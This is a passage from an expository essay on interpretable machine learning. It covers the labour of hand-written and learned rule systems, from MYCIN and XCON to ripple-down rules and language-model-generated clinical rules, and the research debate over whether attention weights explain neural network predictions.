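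Equal accuracy may be the wrong test in some cases. The pneumonia model was dangerous because it assigned low risk to patients with asthma, but that same pattern made it more accurate on past records. A ban based on test scores would let a hospital use a black box with the same flaw, and the flaw might even help the black box pass by raising its score.

Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This fits the evidence better, because the accuracy a bank gives up by using an interpretable model ranges from nothing to a great deal, and for yes-or-no predictions nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which simple model will do best. The bank has to try several, and requiring it to publish the results would let a court, a regulator or a competitor judge whether the difference in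 accuracy justifies the secrecy. The results would need to include strong methods such as EBMs, since a company that reported only a linear model could make its black box look more necessary than it is.

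## The work of writing and maintaining rules

Critics object that interpretable models need a lot of manual work. This work consists of four jobs. For the bank's loan rules, the first is to find out from experienced loan officers what makes a borrower risky. The second is to define the features that the rules mention, for example whether a payment one day overdue counts as late. The third is to set thresholds and limits, such as refusing at three late payments instead of four, or allowing at most ten rules. The fourth is to revise the rules when products, laws or borrowers change. Learning rules from data removes most of the first job but much less of the other three.

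### Expert systems

Expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules, date from the 1970s. Points systems are older. Rudin mentions a 1928 score by Burgess for predicting parole violations, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could read that score, but Burgess had built his prejudices into it.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A small group of doctors and computer scientists wrote its roughly 450 rules over several years. Under one rule, if bacteria had entered the blood through the gut and the sample came from a normally sterile site, MYCIN took this as suggestive evidence that they were *Bacteroides*. In 1979 Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written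 them. The specialists found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford faculty members. But no hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care, partly because doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal.

R1, later called XCON, did go into routine use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began it in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in so many combinations that orders often arrived with parts missing. XCON checked each order, added the missing parts and worked out where everything should go. It had roughly 750 rules when Digital started using it in 1980, and the company set up a permanent group to maintain it. Estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, XCON had 6,200 rules and about half of them changed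 every year. That is about 12 rules per working day. They said it was getting harder to change, and Digital began rewriting it in a stricter rule language.

Cyc is the most ambitious of these projects. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down what everyone knows, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Three decades later Cyc had about 25 million rules and statements, and the work had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Lenat's company sold applications based on Cyc, but the system never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading.

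The three systems had different problems. MYCIN's rules were good enough, but using the system didn't fit into a doctor's working day. XCON was profitable but hard to maintain. Only Cyc's main problem was that there was too much to write.

### Why rules are hard to collect and change

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on some of the first expert systems, called the craft of building them *knowledge engineering*. He argued that its main obstacle was the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*, because getting an expert's knowledge into the program took far longer than programming the machine to use it. A knowledge engineer would interview the expert, turn the answers into rules, test them on some cases and return to the expert with the mistakes. This could take years. Experts often recognise a situation without being able to say how, and the reasons they give may leave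 out conditions that seem too obvious to mention.

The trouble continues after the first version, because a new rule can conflict with old ones. If the bank already refuses late payers, for example, a new rule that approves high earners will contradict the old one for applicants who are both. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. MYCIN's 450 rules form about 101,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 form over 19 million.

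A computer can check many of these pairs, as Siala and colleagues did with their logic solver, but the bank still has to choose whether income or late payments should determine the outcome. Checking pairs isn't always enough, because in systems like MYCIN one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, so a change to one rule may affect conclusions several steps away.

### Ripple-down rules

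Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney encountered this problem in the 1980s with an expert system that commented on thyroid tests. Specialists agreed with about 96% of its comments when it went into use. Raising that to 99.7% took about four years and roughly doubled the rule base. Compton noticed that when the specialists corrected a comment, they pointed to something in the case that supported their conclusion over the wrong one, rather than describing how they had reached it.

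*Ripple-down rules* use this habit. The program stores each rule with the case that prompted someone to write it, called the *cornerstone case*. A correction to the bank's rules would work as follows.

1. The program refuses an applicant under the rule "three or more late payments, refuse". The cornerstone case for that rule is an earlier applicant with four late payments and no savings.
2. A loan officer disagrees with the new refusal and enters "approve".
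3. The program lists the differences between the two applicants. The officer must choose at least one of them as the reason, and picks "savings greater than the loan".
4. The program attaches an exception to the late-payments rule: if the applicant's savings are greater than the loan, approve. It stores the new applicant as the cornerstone case for that exception.

The program still refuses the earlier applicant, because the officer had to choose a condition that doesn't apply to them. The exception doesn't affect applicants whom the late-payments rule never refused, because the program only tests it after that rule has applied, so the officer doesn't need to look at any other rule, however many there are. But the exception also changes the result for other late payers with large savings, some of whom the bank may have refused for good reason. If so, the officer corrects the exception in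 the same way when such a case comes up.

The method has done well in pathology laboratories, where it generates comments that help doctors interpret test results. Compton and colleagues' *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006) describes a laboratory that added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its system interpreted about six million cases. The pathologists wrote the rules as part of their ordinary work, without a knowledge engineer, and typically spent a minute or two on each. This is strong evidence that the bottleneck can be avoided.

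The method depends on people recognising errors quickly, though. A pathologist can recognise a wrong comment immediately, but a bank may wait years to learn that it should have refused a loan, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The method also makes the system somewhat less readable, because the same exception may appear in many places and nobody could hold 16,000 rules in their head. In Lipton's terms, the system is decomposable but not simulatable, although the few rules behind any one comment are easy to show.

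### Rough rules that train another model

Another approach is to let the rules conflict and have a program resolve the conflicts. Ratner and colleagues (2017) did this in *Snorkel*, a system for producing training data. People write short *labelling functions* that each assign a label to an example or abstain. If a bank wants to find borrowers in financial distress from its free-text notes, one function might label any note that mentions a missed payment as "distress", and another might label any note containing "paid in full" as "no distress".

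Snorkel can estimate how reliable each function is without correct labels. It bases the estimates on how often the functions agree with one another, then combines their votes into a probability for each note. A second model trains on these probabilities and can learn to label notes that none of the functions covers. The estimates can be wrong if several functions make the same mistake, because Snorkel counts their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

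In a user study of Snorkel, people spent two and a half hours writing functions to find married couples in news articles. Their models had an average F1 score of 30.4 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Ratner and colleagues base their claim that experts build models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel on this comparison. Both scores are low, so the study doesn't show that the models were ready to use.

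Labelling functions reduce the work of supplying examples, but they don't necessarily produce an interpretable model. The model trained on the resulting labels is usually a neural network, and it may rely on patterns that appear in none of the functions. Treating the functions as the model's reasons would be the same mistake as trusting an unfaithful post-hoc explanation.

### The work that remains when a program learns the rules

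CORELS found its three rules for Broward County without anyone interviewing a judge, and Rudin puts the search time at under a minute. People still had to decide that "prior offences" should be a single count, divide ages into bands, and choose λ, the penalty that favours a list of three rules over one of ten. Some learners automate part of this work. EBMs, for example, divide numerical features into bands themselves. But a program can only choose among the features it receives, so if nobody has recorded a borrower's savings, no algorithm will find a rule about them. Networks that base their predictions on named concepts involve similar work, since someone must name and label the concepts.

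The bank maintains the model by retraining it on recent cases instead of editing rules, so nobody has to check a new rule against every old one. But someone has to notice that conditions have changed, and new outcomes take time to arrive. The Broward list, for example, predicts new charges within two years. If the county changed its bail policy, an expert could rewrite a rule the same day, but collecting complete outcomes under the new policy would take at least two years.

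Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. Requiring a model to be short, or to respect expert knowledge, usually makes a good one harder to find. Experts must also help decide what "interpretable" means in their field and which features to use. If the data are clean, complete and free of misleading correlations, she says, training a black box is much easier. Many organisations also have no analysts who know how to build interpretable models.

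She answers that for high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed or needlessly complicated model. This is plausible because much of the work is done only once. If an interpretable model costs an extra $100,000 to build and decides 50,000 cases, that adds $2 per decision, which is trivial compared with a mistaken month in jail. The extra cost is also smaller when the data are messy, because a careful team would have to clean them for a black box too.

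The argument's weakness is that the people who pay for the work aren't the people who suffer from the mistakes. Rudin herself points out that a typing error in a complicated score may keep a prisoner in jail for years longer but costs the company that sells the score nothing. A company that compares only its own costs may therefore still choose the black box. The argument is a better reason to require companies to do the work than to expect them to do it voluntarily. It also applies only when the stakes are high. For a model that recommends films, the extra $100,000 may well be a waste.

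### Features and rules taken from black boxes

Several researchers try to reduce the manual work by training a black box first and using what it has learned. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, argue that accurate interpretable models need time-consuming work on features, which their method, SAFE, automates. For each numerical feature, such as income, SAFE sets everyone's income to the same value, averages the black box's predictions, and repeats this for other values to get a curve of average prediction against income. It then splits income into bands at the points where the curve changes. For categorical features, it merges categories that lead to similar predictions. Finally, it trains a logistic regression on the resulting yes-or-no features.

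Gosiewska and Biecek tested SAFE on 30 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They generally found no significant loss of accuracy compared with the black boxes, but results varied widely around the averages. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Data set | Plain logistic regression | Black box | Logistic regression with SAFE features |
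|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| German credit | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Monk's problem 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The black box is a tuned ensemble of boosted trees in the first three rows and a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, in the last. SAFE recovered most of the black box's advantage on electricity prices but almost none on Monk's problem 1, an artificial puzzle, probably because the answer there depends partly on whether two features match. SAFE examines one feature at a time, so in the earlier example of income and loan currencies its curves would be flat and it would find nothing to cut. An analyst who suspected the pattern could solve that problem by adding one feature, "income and loan are in different currencies". Gosiewska and Biecek themselves say that automated transformations are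 often worse than manual ones.

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, extract both rules and features from a network. They train a transformer on patient records, which represents each patient as a list of 16 to 128 numbers, and fit small decision trees to those numbers. A doctor cannot interpret a rule such as "number 3 is above 0.52". They therefore measure which original features most influence the numbers in each rule and train a new shallow tree on the top-ranked features.

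These translated rules did better than rules learned directly from the original features on five of six data sets. On a survey of 253,680 Americans, the score for predicting diabetes rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call this score AUROC but compute it as the average of the share of positive cases the rule catches and the share of negative cases it correctly leaves out. A coin toss would score 0.5. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the method used test patients to work out which features mattered. Translation can also lose most of what the network found. For heart disease, the rules about the network's numbers scored 0.99, but their translations scored 0.72, not much above the 0.68 for rules learned directly.

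In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve a rule set that imitates the network instead of translating it. The program starts with a population of rule sets, scores each by how often it agrees with the network, and combines and mutates the best ones over many generations. It rejects mutations that produce contradictory or redundant conditions, such as "under 20 and over 30", and a second objective favours sets with fewer conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues report that this makes the rule sets much simpler, and that the method works almost as well with randomly generated patients in place of the network's training data.

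This process produces rules automatically, but a person still has to review them. The score rewards agreement with the network, so if the network had learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, an accurate imitation would contain the same rule. The conditions may also multiply features or raise them to powers, and a doctor might struggle to judge whether the square of one measurement should exceed twice another.

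### Rules written by language models

A language model seems well suited to easing Feigenbaum's bottleneck, because it was trained on much of what experts have written. Medical guidelines are a natural test because they consist largely of if-then advice, but turning them into programs in earlier languages, such as Arden Syntax, took extensive manual work.

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to turn clinical guidelines from NICE, which publishes them for England and Wales, into rules. The model first listed the medical terms in a guideline, such as symptoms and scans, then the relations between them, such as "the patient has" or "offer", and finally wrote the rules in a logic-programming language. The researchers gave it six worked examples, all from the pancreatic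 cancer guideline. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer.

Three clinicians compared every rule with the original text. They judged about 55% of the lung cancer translations completely correct, and results were better for pancreatic cancer, the source of the examples. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent", while invented content was rare. The model also failed to represent the instruction to do a scan *before* draining the bile duct, because it didn't treat the drainage as a separate step. Some sentences produced no rule, such as one about what every regional cancer service should provide, which doesn't apply to individual patients.

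Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient descriptions. The rules produced 59 of the 77 correct recommendations and seven incorrect ones, for an F1 score of 0.825. Seven of the 18 omissions involved the same recommendation. Most errors arose when the language model extracted facts from the descriptions, so even perfect rules would have given wrong advice. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, leaving the rest untested.

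Gaps in hospital records are another danger, because the logic language treats anything a record doesn't mention as false. A rule for patients without jaundice would apply to a patient who has jaundice but whose doctor forgot to record it. A person has to decide what a missing entry means, because translating the guideline can't settle that.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert review remains necessary and that the system isn't ready for clinical use. They consider partly wrong rules easier to fix than missing ones. That is true once someone has found the fault, but a rule that has lost the word "urgent" looks complete, so the fault is harder to notice than a missing rule. They didn't measure whether checking the rules takes less time than writing them. The test still required the writing, because it used hand-written versions of both guidelines as the standard of correctness.

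Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) use patient data for more of the checking in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*. Their program, AgentScore, builds checklists in which each "yes" adds one point. Earlier checklist learners choose from a fixed set of conditions, so people must prepare any conditions that combine or compare measurements. In AgentScore, a language model proposes conditions from descriptions of the features and summary statistics, without access to individual records. Ordinary code then keeps a condition only if it has some predictive value by itself and doesn't pick out nearly the same patients as one already kept. A second language model rejects conditions that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist, which AgentScore tests on further patients.

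One checklist, for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis, uses lung function as a percentage of the normal value. It gives a point for each of the following:

- Lung function has fallen by at least 15% from the patient's best in five years.
- Lung function is 50% or less.
- Lung function is 30% or less.
- The patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

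Two points mean high risk, so a patient whose lung function is 25% is at high risk whatever the other answers. A reader can see this but might not notice it at first.

Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had a mean AUROC of 0.71. Decision trees scored 0.73 and logistic regression 0.72, while an earlier method for learning checklists scored 0.62. When a language model wrote the checklist without the data checks, the mean fell to 0.59. The model's training text was thus a useful source of ideas for rules, but those rules still needed to be tested against data.

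Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians four of the checklists next to scores from another program, FasterRisk. The clinicians judged AgentScore's version easier to use at the bedside in 71% of comparisons and said they would rather deploy it in 81%. The researchers had told them to assume that both were equally accurate, so these answers concern convenience, not whether the conditions are medically right, which a language model had judged. People still had to define the eight kinds of condition that the model could propose and prepare the summaries of each patient's history. The researchers say that someone must also check for unfairness between groups of patients.

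### Revising rules with language models

XCON's history suggests that the larger saving would come from maintenance. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a set of clinical rules as a short computer program and then revises it repeatedly. After each revision, the model receives a sample of the training cases that the rules still get wrong, and a sample of those that the previous version got right but the new one gets wrong. The second sample is similar to cornerstone cases, because it shows which old decisions a change has broken. But it serves only as a warning, and the next version can still be worse. The system keeps every version and finally selects the one that does best on separate validation cases.

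In one example, the first version of the rules caught about 95% of the positive cases but correctly identified only about 15% of the negative ones. The tenth version balanced the two much better, and each revision included the changed code and a written reason. A hospital could inspect this history in a way that it couldn't inspect a neural network's retraining.

The accuracy results are less impressive than they look. Xu and colleagues mainly report F1 on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where a rule that labels every case positive scores 0.667. For predicting depression from blood measurements, the best of seven language models produced rules that scored 0.664. These rules correctly classified 90% of the positive cases but only 19% of the negative ones, so they were right about 55% of the time. Results for critical-care patients were better, with scores up to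 0.731.

Their maintenance test imitates a real change in how doctors assess sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors once used a set of criteria called SIRS, and later moved to a score for organ failure called SOFA. Xu and colleagues trained rules on 1,000 patients with the SIRS measurement, then replaced it with SOFA and provided data from only 40 new patients. Revising the old rules gave an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for writing new ones from the same 40 patients. But the share of correct predictions was 58.9% for the revised rules and 59.1% for the new ones. The revised rules predicted "yes" more often, which raised F1 but not accuracy. The experiment shows that a language model can adapt rules to a new measurement, but not that revising them is better than writing new ones.

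The automatic checks cover things such as whether the program runs, but they don't establish that the medical reasons in its comments are correct. All the tests used past records, and Xu and colleagues say hospitals would need to try the method prospectively before relying on it.

Changes in medical advice, as opposed to measurements, raise a further problem, because a language model may have learned the old advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two tasks for a model when a guideline changes: recognising that the recommendation is different, and incorporating the whole change in its answer. To check the automatic scoring, two clinicians rated 300 answers covering 12 types of revision. They had the old recommendation, the new evidence and a verified current recommendation to compare with each answer. A hospital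 that let a language model update its rules would need similar material and someone qualified to verify it.

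## Attention weights as explanations

Reading a network through its attention weights takes none of the manual work that rules need, because the network computes the weights for every prediction. A program can display them as shading over a text, darker for larger weights. Attention spread from machine translation in the mid-2010s. Earlier translation networks compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Attention let the network draw on different words of the original for each word of the translation.

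### How attention works

Suppose a bank's network reads the note "paid late again" and predicts whether the borrower will default.

1. The network represents each word as a *vector*, which is a list of numbers. From it the network computes a *key*, which affects how much weight the word gets, and a *value*, which is what the word adds to the result.
2. The network compares another vector, the *query*, with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the *scores* are 2, 1 and 0.
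3. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.107. The attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.
4. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. If the values are 0.1, 2 and 1, the result is 0.646, which here counts towards default.

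In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d, which the example leaves out, stops the scores from growing with d. Some networks compute the scores differently, but they still apply the softmax and use the resulting weights to sum the values.

| Word | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Result if the word is removed |
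|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 1.731 |
| late | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 | 0.207 |
| again | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.611 |

"Paid" has the largest weight but contributes the least, because its value is so small. "Late" supplies about three quarters of the result. But removing "paid" changes the result more than removing either of the other words, because the remaining weights must still add up to 1 and most of the freed weight goes to "late". The importance of "paid" therefore depends on whether it is measured by contribution or by the effect of removal, and a reader can't tell from the weight alone which measure applies. In real networks the values are vectors with many entries, and later calculations determine whether each entry counts for or against default.

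### Networks designed to be read through attention

RETAIN predicts illness from a patient's past visits. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, wanted the accuracy of a *recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. Such a summary is hard to interpret because it mixes all the earlier visits. RETAIN therefore uses recurrent networks only to compute weights. One network gives each visit an attention weight, and another gives each visit a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that adjusts the vectors of the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded there. The contribution of code k in visit j is

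αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ),

where αⱼ is the weight of the visit, eₖ is the vector for the code, βⱼ is the list of adjustments, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and w converts the result into a score. These contributions and a constant add up to the log-odds of the illness. RETAIN is in effect an additive model that computes new coefficients for each patient, and its display of contributions avoids the problem with "paid" because it includes the values as well as the weights.

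Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who didn't. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of each code. Choi and colleagues also examined RETAIN's explanations for one patient, who had skin problems and later heart problems. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed most. When they reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%.

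This reversal also shows what RETAIN leaves unexplained. The vector for each code doesn't depend on when the visit took place, so the whole fall in risk came from changes in the weights, which two recurrent networks had computed in a way that nobody can follow. The contributions break the score down exactly, but Choi and colleagues calculate them with the weights held fixed. If a doctor deleted a diagnosis from the record, the weights on all the other codes could change too, and the risk might not fall by the amount displayed.

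RETAIN processes visits from the latest to the earliest, partly to imitate doctors. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted it to predict blood glucose in people with diabetes and found no apparent benefit from the reversed order. The resemblance to a doctor's reasoning may make the explanations more plausible, but it is not evidence that they are faithful.

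*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) applies attention to the columns of a table in several steps. At each step, a *mask* gives every feature a weight, and the network multiplies the features by their weights before processing them. TabNet replaces softmax with *sparsemax*, which can make weights exactly zero, so that those features add nothing to the step's output. For example, sparsemax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0. TabNet also combines the masks into one importance figure per feature, counting each step in proportion to the size of its output.

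Arık and Pfister checked the masks on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. In one test, a switch feature determined which of two groups of features set the outcome. After training on 10 million cases, TabNet gave weight to the switch and almost none to irrelevant features. On a mushroom data set, where smell alone correctly classifies more than 98.5% of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, TabNet assigned 43% of the importance to smell. LIME and two other post-hoc methods assigned it less than 30%.

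These results are encouraging, but like the husky and flute maps, the masks show which features the network uses, not how it uses them. The switch gets a weight like any other feature, and nothing in the display identifies it as a switch. Arık and Pfister acknowledge that a mask would give a feature's importance directly only if the processing after it were linear, which it isn't. TabNet also learned to classify poker hands with 99.2% accuracy, against 71.1% for XGBoost, but a list of the cards it relied on couldn't explain why a hand is a flush.

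The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecasts a quantity for several future dates at once, such as a shop's sales on each day of the next month. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) gave it two kinds of weights in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. Selection weights show how much the model draws on each variable at each date, such as holidays or past customer numbers. Attention weights show how much it draws on each past date. Most transformers run several attention calculations, known as *heads*, side by side, and each head has its own values. Lim and colleagues made the heads share their values, so that averaging the heads' weights gives a single set to plot.

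*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* proposes using the weights to find the variables that matter most overall, lasting patterns such as weekly cycles, and unusual events. The weights are better evidence of a weekly cycle than of the reasons for a single forecast, since a peak every seven days across thousands of forecasts is unlikely to be an accident. A recurrent network processes the dates before the attention layer does, so in a single forecast a large weight on last Tuesday may reflect information from Monday.

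### The argument for reading weights as reasons

People who treat the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for a prediction usually don't state their argument, which seems to need four premises.

1. All the information that the network uses passes through the weighted average.
2. A larger weight means a larger influence on that average.
3. The vector at each position represents the word at that position.
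4. If the network had weighted other words heavily, it would have made a different prediction.

The first premise is true of a simple text classifier with one attention layer just before the output. The second is false for "paid late again" if influence means contribution, though larger weights could still go with larger contributions in most real cases. Whether the third is true depends on the *encoder*, the part of the network that processes the words before the attention layer. It is true if the encoder processes each word separately. If the encoder is a recurrent network, the vector at "again" may summarize the whole note, so a large weight on "again" may have nothing to do with that word.

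The fourth premise is also false in the example. Weights of 0.393, 0 and 0.607 ignore "late" completely but give the same result as before, 0.646. Longer texts allow far more freedom. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights, and a yes-or-no prediction depends on one number. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 and to produce that number fixes only two of them, leaving up to 177 free to vary as long as none becomes negative. The main point of dispute became whether a good explanation needs the fourth premise at all.

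### Experiments on recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks with one attention layer. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so the vector at each word can reflect every other word. For comparison, they trained networks that encode each word separately. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and answering questions about a passage.

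They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings by two other measures. The *gradient* measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. *Leave-one-out* measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If there are no ties, a score of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives averages for some of the tasks. For tasks with two classes, the figures are for the second class.

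| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey messages | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in hospital notes | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
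| Questions that need two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

With a BiLSTM, attention agrees only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out. The low scores could partly be noise, since most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed considerably better on almost every task. Scores were higher for networks that process words separately, which suggests that the recurrent encoder causes the weak agreement and hence that the third premise fails. Jain and Wallace don't claim that gradients or leave-one-out give the true importance of a word, and they admit that no objective threshold exists for how high the agreement should be.

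In their other experiments, they changed only the attention weights of the trained network. In one, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. For example, the network gave a bad film review a 1% chance of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Shuffling changed this by a median of 0.6 percentage points.

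In the other experiment, a program searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than one percentage point (five for question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to 0.69, for sets that put weight on entirely different words. The program often found weights close to the maximum difference. For the same film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 1%. A person who saw only the second display would give a different reason for the prediction.

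Positive cases of diabetes were an exception. A few words in the notes identify these patients with near certainty, and moving the attention weights away from those words greatly changed the prediction. Attention may therefore be more informative when the evidence is concentrated in a few words than when it is spread across a text.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, ignoring what the encoder had done to the words. This narrower question is close to the second premise. They trained networks to sort questions on Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some networks had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer over the words in each sentence and a final one over the sentences, and the tests changed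 only the final layer.

Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the remainder of the network. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which supports treating attention weights as a measure of importance. But with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the predicted class. This surprised them, because most of the documents had only a few sentences. They suggest one reason is repetition. A question about sport, for example, may mention the subject in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

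They then removed vectors one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight, which takes account of the values. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In some networks that attended to hundreds of words, the class changed only after nearly all of them were removed, so even a perfect ranking would be too long to serve as an explanation.

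The encoder made a large difference here too. When the encoder could combine a word only with its close neighbours, the predicted class changed much sooner, and without an encoder it changed sooner still. In networks without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. These networks were two to six percentage points less accurate than recurrent ones, so a designer can get more readable weights by accepting a modest loss of accuracy.

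### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention correlates poorly with the other measures but reject the argument based on altered weights. They object that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as independent of the network. The network learned to compute its weights together with everything else, and it might never produce the substitute weights for any text. Jain and Wallace also searched for substitutes separately for each text, which gave them great freedom, and did not show that any single trained network would produce such weights consistently.

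Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction even if it isn't the only one. Explanations by rules clearly don't have to be unique, since a loan applicant may match two rules that are each enough for a refusal, though the bank can then check both. The altered attention weights show only that the network could have reached the same prediction by another route, whereas a display of attention is meant to show the route it took.

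They proposed four tests for BiLSTM networks with one attention layer.

1. Fix all the weights to be equal and retrain the network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network doesn't need attention for the task, and its weights explain little.
2. Train the same network from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If they improve its predictions, they contain real information about which words matter.
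4. Train a complete second network to imitate the predictions of the first while using attention weights that are as different as possible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news tasks, including distinguishing baseball from hockey, because equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." The table gives F1 scores for the other four tasks. Its last four columns are for the simpler network, with attention weights from different sources.

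| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, its own weights | Simple, BiLSTM's weights | Simple, second network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
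| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights learned in its own training. This is good evidence that attention picks out informative words rather than weighting words arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that the weights explain the BiLSTM's predictions, because weights can be useful to one network even if the network that produced them barely depends on them. The BiLSTM also processed the whole text before computing the weights, so they may give the simple network some of the results of that processing as well as identifying the right words.

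Retraining from different random starting points left the attention weights fairly stable for SST but changed them a lot for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's discovery of very different weights is therefore less striking for those patients, since ordinary retraining changes the weights anyway. But anyone reading these weights as explanations would see reasons that depend partly on the random numbers at the start of training.

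The fourth test partly supports each side. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a second network that matched the first in accuracy but whose attention weights differed by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. A network trained only to copy the first one's predictions, with no reward for different weights, differed by 0.10 or less. So substitute weights exist in complete, working networks, but extreme ones were harder to find than the text-by-text search had implied.

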